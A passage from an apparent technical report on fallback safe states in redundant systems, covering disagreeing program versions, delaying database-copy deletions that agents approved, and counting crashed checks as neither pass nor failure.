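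A fallback is a safe state that the system enters when something may be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs disagreed, and a system for the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 that disconnected when its two programs disagreed, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. Such a fallback protects only against errors that make the programs disagree.

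If two of the 27 programs had been set to stop whenever they disagreed, they would on average have given a wrong answer on at most 13 of the million inputs, compared with 37 for a vote among three. They would also have stopped about 1,380 times (this report's calculation). Stopping that often may be acceptable for a railway signal, but not for a system that has to keep working.

Disconnecting the database copy for a week before deleting it can catch a mistake even when all the agents agree. If people or programs still need the copy, they will probably notice that it is gone, even if the agents approved the deletion because of a common cause missing from the map. Engineers can then reconnect it. A week is too short for a copy that people use only once a month, so the delay should be longer than the longest expected gap between uses.

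A fallback also has to cover failures of the checks themselves. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish systems that block an action when a check crashes from systems that allow the action. They also record a crashed check as neither a pass nor a failure, because counting it as a pass would make the system look more reliable than it is. If the database system treated crashed checks as approvals, one server outage could disable every check that runs on that server and let unsafe deletions through.
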